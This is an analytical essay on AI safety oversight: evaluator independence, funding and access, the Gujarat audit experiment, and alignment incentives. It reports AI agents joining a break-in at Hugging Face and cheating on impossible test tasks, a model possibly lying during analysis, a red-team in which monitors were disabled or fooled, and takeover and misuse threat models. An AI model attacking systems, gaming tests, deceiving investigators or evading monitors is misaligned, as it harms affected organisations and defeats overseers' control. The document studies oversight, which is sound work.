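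Some public statements are much riskier for an employee than others. Hubinger's estimate sounds shocking, but Anthropic itself warns investors about existential risk. He would probably risk more by saying that managers had rejected a particular finding because it would delay a release. Accounts that specific are rare, perhaps because such decisions are rare, or because confidentiality rules and fear prevent people from describing them.

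People who leave have interests too. They may want to defend their reputations, justify a difficult decision or attract support for new work. Politicians also influence whose account reaches the public. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of New York's City Council asked Coxon to testify while the council was considering bills on AI safeguards. Legislators who want such bills have a reason to invite worried former employees, though representatives of large AI companies were also due to appear.

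### Whether staying gives more influence

Many safety researchers stay at their companies because they think they can do more good inside. Hassabis makes a similar argument. He told his biographer that he first wanted legal safeguards for DeepMind that didn't depend on trust, but later decided to build trust and have a seat "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat when Google negotiated with the Pentagon, and the contract still contained no binding limits.

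This is a fair challenge, but one contract can't show what Hassabis has prevented elsewhere. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. People who stay can rarely publicise such successes, because they would have to reveal a dangerous plan that their employer had dropped. The argument for staying is also convenient for people with high salaries and valuable shares, so it is hard for anyone, including them, to tell whether they are staying out of good judgement or self-interest.

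Korbak's work on the Hugging Face investigation is probably the best recent example of influence from inside. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and argued with the company's managers that METR needed more access, which an outsider couldn't have done. METR's report revealed how many agents had joined the attack, and Coxon said it was one of the things that alarmed him. OpenAI dismissed Korbak about five weeks after METR published the report.

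## Who pays and admits outside evaluators

OpenAI could dismiss Korbak but not the METR staff he worked with. An outside evaluator can still depend on a developer for money, access or its next assignment. The best evidence on how such dependence affects inspectors comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its dirtier industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included some safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping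 some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
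- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangement lowered this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than comparable plants under the old system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

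Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't just due to more honest firms joining the scheme.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some readings were repeated. The experiment therefore supports making all four changes together, and someone proposing only a central fund for AI evaluators can't cite the 80% figure as support.

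Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in at least two ways. A second team can repeat an emissions reading and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its users. Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant or cut off its electricity, which is presumably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up. An accurate report on an AI model may have much less effect if nobody has to act on it.

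### Who controls an AI evaluator's work

The experiment changed who chose the auditors and who paid them. For AI evaluators, it also matters who gives them access and who decides what they can publish. The table shows these arrangements for METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers; Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally; and the British and American government institutes. The entries for the first three cover their recent work with OpenAI.

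| | METR | Apollo Research | Goodfire | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The government, if the developer agrees |
| Who pays? | Donors; developers provide free use of models | Unclear | Unclear | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, by voluntary agreement |
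| Who controls publication? | METR, but the developer can redact | Apollo, but the developer can redact | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | The government, and the developer for its own secrets |

A government institute has its own budget, but it can lose access if a company ends their agreement. Voluntary access can still produce useful results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to control the computer systems the agent was using, and the full attack worked about half the time.

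Developers also control how they present outsiders' findings in their own safety documents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo and another evaluator, Pattern Labs, had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. OpenAI said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", so the company judges what is relevant.

### METR's funding

METR is unusually careful to avoid developers' money. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, a rule it repeats on its *Why donate?* page.

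METR's tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists $13,603,035 in contributions, or 99.7% of METR's revenue. In October of that year, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that the Audacious Project had raised about $38 million for work by METR and RAND on testing for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. The 2024 contributions may already include some of that $17 million, so adding the two figures could count some money twice.

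METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at the same rate. It therefore relied on continued giving from its donors, who include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backers may owe much of their wealth to AI. The UK AI Security Institute also funds METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. Having several kinds of funders makes METR less likely to depend on any one funder's approval.

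METR accepts free use of developers' models, which saves it a lot of money, but it probably depends most on access to the companies. If METR fell out with OpenAI, donors could keep it open but couldn't get it back into OpenAI's offices.

### Inside the Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented example of this dependence. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment from the company but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models.

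OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and asked to include the question of whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the behaviour. That question could have helped OpenAI by shifting some blame onto the test, but it was also reasonable. METR found that many of the test's tasks were impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

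METR has described what independent investigators need after an incident like this, as The Decoder reported. Its access at OpenAI met only some of those needs:

| What investigators need | What METR had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | One of the two models, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Full records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, including the agents' reasoning, though most lacked a small part |
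| To interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the other model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data.

At first, OpenAI provided about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them a much larger set. To check that set, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender. It concluded that the records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An investigator who doesn't control the data can therefore test whether it is complete, though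 METR couldn't have done so without OpenAI's cooperation.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol was one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often made mistakes and tended to accept the agents' view of events. METR also couldn't rule out that it had lied. A rival's model might have been a better choice, but OpenAI would understandably hesitate to give its confidential records to a competitor's system.

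In its investigation, METR didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. It also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident, which it hadn't seen before publication.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it said OpenAI had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

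The published report still embarrassed OpenAI, which is good evidence that METR wasn't just writing what the company wanted. But METR acknowledged that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said this worry had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its main conclusions. An auditor in Gujarat had a similar reason to be lenient, since a plant that disliked the auditor's report could hire someone else.

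### What OpenAI's embedded evaluators can do

METR had worked inside AI developers before Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators in September 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test whether the company's monitoring software would detect it. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

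METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. It still published the uncomfortable conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small operation without human permission, although they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

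A pilot at OpenAI that summer had stricter publication terms than the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the company's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

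In September, Altman pledged to have evaluators with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including Transluce, which examines how AI models behave. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice | Four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
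| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators still get much more access than most outsiders, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

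The outside evaluators have less access than OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four were really allowed to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee might therefore keep quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

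Apollo's publication terms also make it hard to use what employees say. Suppose an approved researcher told Apollo that managers had turned off a monitor to speed up training. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limited the conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers might never learn about the monitor.

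Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce would come closest with a study it hopes to conduct in early 2027 of how test results inform the company's decisions to release models. The three dismissed researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni says that while he still worked at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all.

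OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. These are the first agreements, so the arrangement may well improve, but OpenAI would still choose the evaluators, and the scope would still need its agreement.

### Pooled funding and random assignment

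Developers could pay for evaluations through a common fund run by people who don't work for them. This would help commercial evaluators most, because they might otherwise soften a report to keep a client. It would change much less for METR, which already refuses company money.

Cost is a weak objection to a fund like this, at least for the largest developers. METR's spending in 2024 would have paid for about six hours of Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Staff time and delays are probably a larger burden. A small developer might struggle with these even if the fund paid every evaluator's fee, so the requirements for each developer should probably depend on how powerful its models are.

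Random assignment would stop developers from choosing evaluators they expect to be lenient. It is harder to arrange in AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. OpenAI's four evaluators have different skills, and a group that studies models' internal workings can't simply replace one that investigates incidents. Until there are more evaluators, the fund could choose a suitable one itself, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

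The equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings would be having a second evaluator rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. The second evaluator would need the same access as the first.

### Rights of access and protection for testers

A law could require developers to give investigators specified records after a serious incident, much as air accident investigators can demand evidence from an airline. This would address METR's main weakness more directly than any change in funding. Developers would have less power to punish a critical report by denying access next time, and investigators could examine training data and safeguards without first negotiating to include them.

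Lawsuits can also force companies to produce evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case goes far enough, it could reveal internal records like those that exposed the tobacco companies. But this would take years and come after the harm, so it can't replace routine evaluation.

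Other researchers test public models without an agreement with the developer. A company can close their accounts or threaten legal action if they break its terms of use, even if they are looking for dangerous faults. Legal protection for people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly would reduce these risks. It would not help researchers who need to study an unreleased model, and the law would have to distinguish honest testers from attackers posing as researchers.

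The strongest objection to wider access is security. Evaluators may learn secrets that are worth billions of dollars to a rival or useful to a foreign government. They may also have to run dangerous models with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found cases where its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test.

These reasons justify strict conditions, but they don't justify letting the developer decide everything. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the evaluators and gave them devices that never left the building, which reduced the danger without limiting what they could conclude. Similarly, a neutral reviewer with security clearance could decide whether a passage would reveal a secret, so the company couldn't redact it just by calling it confidential.

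### Audits required by law

Illinois law requires audits of frontier developers from 2028. If the law takes effect as planned, the developers it covers won't be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting evaluators. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have prevented states from requiring independent evaluations, so Congress could still override the requirement before the first audits.

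Requiring companies to hire auditors doesn't ensure honest reports. Gujarat had required audits for more than a decade before the experiment, yet more than a quarter of the audits in the comparison group contained a false reading. The effect of the Illinois audits will depend on who can choose and dismiss the auditor, whether anyone checks the work, and what happens after a bad report. An auditor could also confirm that a developer had followed its own safety framework without assessing whether the framework was strict enough.

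There may not be enough skilled people to do these audits. METR and Redwood supplied staff for both the Hugging Face investigation and the monitoring pilot, and METR is also one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. If every large developer needs a team that understands training, cybersecurity and models' internal workings, the same few organisations could have too much work or conflicts of interest between clients. More auditors applied to join the Gujarat experiment than it needed, probably because the pay covered the cost of doing the job properly. Guaranteed funding might attract more people to AI evaluation too, but training them would take time, and developers can offer the best ones much higher salaries.

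## Whether incentives belong at the centre of safety research

The researchers who redesigned Gujarat's audits treated the auditors' incentives as part of the problem. Some people think AI safety researchers should do the same with developers' incentives and make them central to the field. Others would leave them to economists and regulators. Part of this disagreement is about the word "central", which can mean at least three things:

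- Incentives are a topic to study. Safety researchers should find out which precautions a developer will pay for, just as they find out why models deceive.
- Incentives are a source of bias to correct for. Researchers can keep studying the same technology, but they should change how they choose questions and check results.
- Incentives are a cause to remove. Technical work can't succeed until someone changes who owns AI companies or what those companies gain from.

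The claim that incentives are a cause of AI risk and should be removed needs far more evidence than the other claims about them, because it implies that much of today's technical research is premature.

### Techniques that nobody uses

A safety technique prevents harm only if developers use it, and they have less reason to use one that makes a model slower, more expensive or less capable. A researcher could therefore solve a technical problem without preventing any harm. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of aligned AI compared with unaligned AI. According to the same page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it.

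*The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post on AI governance, argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. It notes that in 2023 the industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. This figure is good evidence that companies have better access to officials, but it doesn't show that more meetings for safety groups would change a law, or that the same effort would achieve less in research.

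The best reply to the adoption argument is that researchers can find ways to make models safer with less loss of usefulness. Safety methods often do make models less useful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Newer methods reduced these losses but didn't quite eliminate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that these studies measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

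Some researchers already design techniques with cost in mind. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from. It needs no new algorithm, and it seemed to have only a marginal effect on general abilities. A developer could also use an expensive method only for dangerous tasks. If the method costs ten times as much to run as the usual one and the developer needs it for 1% of tasks, total running costs rise by only 9%. But the developer would have to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand.

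It may be impossible to lower the alignment tax of the safest methods, meaning the money, time or performance given up for safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares methods by the ways they could fail. Two of the most promising in theory were Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world but doesn't act in it, and iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use copies of a weaker model to help train a stronger one. Both have a high alignment tax, so private developers probably won't use them for fear of falling behind.

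Combining several cheap methods helps less if they fail for the same reasons. Suppose three methods each fail 10% of the time. All three fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures always have the same cause.

Researchers who think like a developer also risk asking for too little. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* recommends taking the developer's perspective because company staff often complain about impractical suggestions. But it warns that this habit may have led to too much thought about what to do with weak influence and too little about how to cause major changes.

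The adoption argument is therefore a good reason to study incentives. It supports removing them only where no company will pay for a method unless its rivals do too, as in the race models. Even then, the incentives stop companies from using the method but don't stop researchers from developing it.

### Safety claims from people who profit by them

Most customers can't test whether a model is safe, so they rely on people who gain by saying it is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the European Parliament, which uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives. According to the paper, the Parliament chose Anthropic because the company claimed that its training method, Constitutional AI, makes models value-aligned. The paper also says that nobody had independently evaluated the method.

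One could reply that profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, so people should judge the claim by its content and have others test it. The same applies to Smart and colleagues. Three of the six work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic, and the group's source for the story is earlier work by another of the six. These are reasons to check the story but not to reject it.

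A vague claim is hard to judge by its content. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences, such as which of two answers a person liked better. A customer who wanted to test a company's claim that its model was "value-aligned" would first have to find out what the company meant by the term.

Selective publication can also mislead a careful reader. Suppose a developer runs ten versions of a safety test on an unsafe model, which has an independent 10% chance of passing each one, and publishes only a version that the model passes. An outsider who sees only that version would put the risk of a false pass at 10%, but the chance that the model passes at least one of the ten is about 65%.

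*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes stricter habits for all alignment researchers. They should look for the worst case, whereas ordinary AI research rewards good average scores. They should also share their materials from the start and invite several teams to repeat their results and try to refute them. These habits would catch honest mistakes as well as biased ones, so they are worth adopting even if commercial interests matter little. They also require money and access, so it matters who controls the evaluators.

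The evidence argument supports treating incentives as a source of bias, but it gives no reason to think that technical work will fail until the incentives change.

### Risks that would embarrass the sponsor

Testing published results can't make up for research that nobody did. If sponsors steer money, jobs and computing power, and avoid questions whose answers could hurt them, those questions will get less attention than they deserve. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that sponsors' influence partly explains the neglect of addiction and deskilling, and point out that companies' high salaries draw researchers away from universities.

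The strongest reply is that AI companies fund a lot of research on extreme risks. A company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would be unlikely to fund research into whether its products might deceive their developers or help someone build a biological weapon. As the paper counts showed, universities also publish little on several of the neglected harms.

This reply refutes the simple claim that companies avoid bad news. It is weaker against the narrower claim that they avoid research that would cost them sales, such as a study of whether a popular companion chatbot harms its users. Testing the narrower claim would require records of the research proposed inside a company, which only the company has. Outsiders could estimate how much money each possible result would cost the company, and someone could then check whether it rejected proposals more often when the potential losses were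 larger.

In the meantime, funders can treat the neglect as a possible bias and set aside money for questions that no company wants to ask.

### Whose aims an aligned model serves

A model that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to a bad operator too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this problem for AGI, by which they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. The tradeoff they describe has three steps:

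1. A misaligned AGI would pursue goals that its designers didn't intend. Power is useful for most goals, so it might try to take control from people.
2. An aligned AGI would carry out its operators' plans. If they wanted to dominate everyone else, it could help them do it.
3. Operators can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't follow it. Better alignment therefore reduces the danger of a takeover by AI but can increase the danger of misuse by people.

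They consider two main objections to the first step. An AGI might have easier ways to reach its goals than seizing power, or it might act on habits learned in training instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They reply that seizing power could be easy for a sufficiently superior system, and that habits selected for their usefulness might include seeking power. They think the danger is credible but not established.

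They also argue that the tradeoff isn't inevitable. It depends partly on the alignment target, the group whose goals the system is meant to share. If the target includes everyone whose interests count morally, the system has no outsiders to exploit. The tradeoff also depends on whether the system follows changes in that group's goals. Suppose a country aligns an AGI with a democratic government and a dictator later takes over. A system with dynamic alignment adopts the dictator's goals, while one with static alignment keeps the old goals, so the dictator may be unable to use it. But static alignment becomes misalignment if a group changes its goals for good reasons.

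In practice, the same techniques can change a model's target after training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the researchers who introduced Constitutional AI warned in 2022 that it could make "pernicious systems" easier to train. How easily someone can misuse a technique depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it, but only someone with access to its internals can alter them directly.

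Suppose a new alignment technique lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4%, but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 5%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 12% to 9%, and the technique is worth using. If the chance of misuse rises to 9% instead, the total rises to 13%, and the technique does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates for real techniques. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few of them.

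They don't want to give up on alignment. They suggest looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone precise control over a model's behaviour. They also want technical papers to assess who could misuse a new technique. Some social measures, such as easing competition and requiring outside risk assessments, would probably reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. More public money for alignment research might reduce the risk of takeover but increase the risk of misuse.

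An engineer might reply that people misuse every powerful technology, and that laws are the right remedy. This is convincing for ordinary crimes, but less so if the misuser is the government that makes the laws, or a company too powerful for a government to control.

### Alignment methods as censorship tools

Governments can misuse alignment without AGI. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for preventing harmful answers are already helping governments and companies censor information and manipulate users. They count something as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

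| Method | Safety use | What someone needs to redirect it | Reported political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data for initial training | Remove unsafe or low-quality text | The whole training system and a great deal of computing power | Chinese companies filter out text that contains politically sensitive keywords |
| Further training on preferences, examples or written rules | Make a model helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests | The model itself and moderate to high computing power | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them political |
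| Hidden instructions and filters in use | Block dangerous answers | Control of the running service, at little cost | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

The practice also occurs outside China and in private companies. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Its answers soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, which shows that the method was crude. A more reliable alignment technique might have given Musk the answers he wanted without the scandal.

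These cases, many of them from press reports, are good evidence that people use alignment methods for political control, but weaker evidence that alignment research has increased censorship overall. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a model, as China has done with Western ones, and keyword filters are much older than chatbots. Alignment research may matter most for subtler manipulation, because users notice a refusal more easily than a slanted answer.

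The censorship cases also complicate one remedy for the tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which makes a model harder to trick into bad behaviour. But people living under censorship may need to trick a model to learn what their government wants to hide. Robustness makes all of a model's rules harder to get around, whether they forbid giving advice on making bombs or mentioning the Tiananmen Square massacre.

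Ball and Hackemann also reject a halt to alignment research, because models without safeguards can harm people directly. They want outside audits of how developers train their models, tests for censorship that don't need the developer's help, and enough competing models to give users a choice. These measures could apply to today's companies, so the censorship argument supports studying incentives without first replacing the companies' owners.

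### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that the present economy pursues endless growth instead of human wellbeing and that AI developed in it is unlikely to serve wellbeing, so aligning AI would first require aligning the economy with wellbeing.

They propose a post-growth economy that would aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. It could cap data centres' energy use, turn the main AI companies into non-profits with collective ownership, or place AI development under national or international control. It would also favour AI tools over agents that make their own decisions.

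The argument by O'Neill and colleagues is partly convincing. Competition for profit can reward speed over care, and an energy cap could slow an AI race whatever one thinks about economic growth. But it doesn't follow that the economy has to change before AI can be aligned, partly because they use "aligned" in two senses. They call an economy aligned if it promotes human wellbeing, while a model is aligned if it pursues the goals people intended. A company can build a pacemaker that works even if it cares only about profit, and a model trained by a well-meaning cooperative can still learn the wrong goal.

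O'Neill and colleagues connect the two senses by saying that developers in a growth economy would be training AGI to pursue exponential growth. But developers mostly train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks. The profit motive affects which tasks they choose, but choosing tasks for profit is different from giving the model profit or growth as its own goal.

O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to meet several minimum needs within limits, instead of maximising one quantity. This might prevent some extreme behaviour, but a powerful system told to guarantee enough food for everyone could keep acquiring land and energy to protect against a shortage. Its designers would also have to make sure it had learned the right limits, so the technical problem would remain.

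The claim that the risks would be much lower in a post-growth economy is mostly an assumption. The support for it is a list of that economy's features, including a milder race between companies, with no test of whether the economy would have them or whether they would make AI safer. The data cover the speed of AI progress, forecasts of economic output and job satisfaction in 417 occupations. Changing a company's legal form may also achieve little by itself, since OpenAI began as a non-profit and still joined the race. Rival states could continue racing even if companies stopped.

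O'Neill and colleagues even suggest that AGI could help a democratic society plan how to meet people's needs. People could safely rely on its plans only if researchers had already solved much of the technical safety problem.

### The case for keeping incentives at the edge

Someone who can find a hidden goal in a model's internals may know nothing about company law, and could waste years trying to reform it. Roytburg and Miller describe a related criticism of AI ethics, that engineers struggle to turn calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model. Specialisation is a good reason for most technical researchers to keep doing technical work, but the field can still study incentives by including economists and lawyers, just as medicine includes people who study how hospitals are paid.

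Another concern is that focusing on incentives could make safety research less politically neutral. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) builds on an international report backed by 33 governments. Many of them would probably have withdrawn their support if that report had called for an end to economic growth or for public ownership of AI companies. Researchers who attack companies may also lose access to the best models, and David Krueger, quoted in *Transformer*, observes that work without such access can feel less relevant.

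But neutrality gives only limited protection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a 2023 US order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, and that this oversight ended after a change of government. It ended even though the requirement was far from a radical economic reform. Also, if researchers avoid studying incentives in order to keep their access, the companies' interests are already shaping their work, and they should at least say what they left out.

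The best argument against waiting for economic reform is that a technical failure would be dangerous whoever owned the system. A model that hides its goals could deceive a ministry or a charity as easily as a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, warns that a careless centralised project could damage national security more than the present arrangement. But an owner's interests can affect how likely a failure is, for instance by determining how long testers get before a release. Incentives may therefore be worth studying and correcting even if no change of ownership would make AI safe.

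### What each meaning would change

| Meaning of "central" | Main support | Change to a research programme |
|---|---|---|
| A topic to study | Developers may not use a technique; an aligned model can serve a harmful operator | Measure what precautions cost, and assess who could misuse each technique |
| A bias to correct for | Interested parties make safety claims; sponsors may avoid awkward questions | Have others repeat tests, and reserve money for neglected risks |
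| A cause to remove | The economic alignment argument; the high cost of the safest methods | Put institutional reform first and postpone much technical work |

Suppose a company that makes AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, offers researchers its usage records and suggests a four-week study of whether users feel less lonely. The study could be accurate and still miss emotional dependence, which may take months to develop.

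Researchers who treated incentives as a topic would also study the features that earn the company money. They could randomly give half of new users the normal companion and the other half a version that never sends messages asking them to come back. After six months they would compare how many users in each group had become dependent and how many had renewed their subscriptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dependence from 12% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 880 people in each group to finish the study. If renewals fell from 50% to 45%, the company would lose a tenth of its renewal income, and a regulator would know roughly how much the safer design cost.

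To correct for bias, the researchers would ask former users and clinicians which harms to measure, publish their plan before seeing any data, and keep the right to publish whatever they found. They would also follow people who stopped using the AI companion, because the company's records would end when those people left. A second team would then repeat the analysis. These rules would limit a researcher's bias towards finding harm as much as a company's bias against finding it.

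People who see the profit motive as a cause that should be removed could test their view with a third group. Its members would use the same model, provided by a non-profit whose income didn't depend on how long people used it or whether they renewed. If they became dependent just as often, the problem might be the constant availability of an agreeable companion. If far fewer did, that would be a good reason to change how companies make money from AI companions, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect the same change to stop a model from deceiving its developer.
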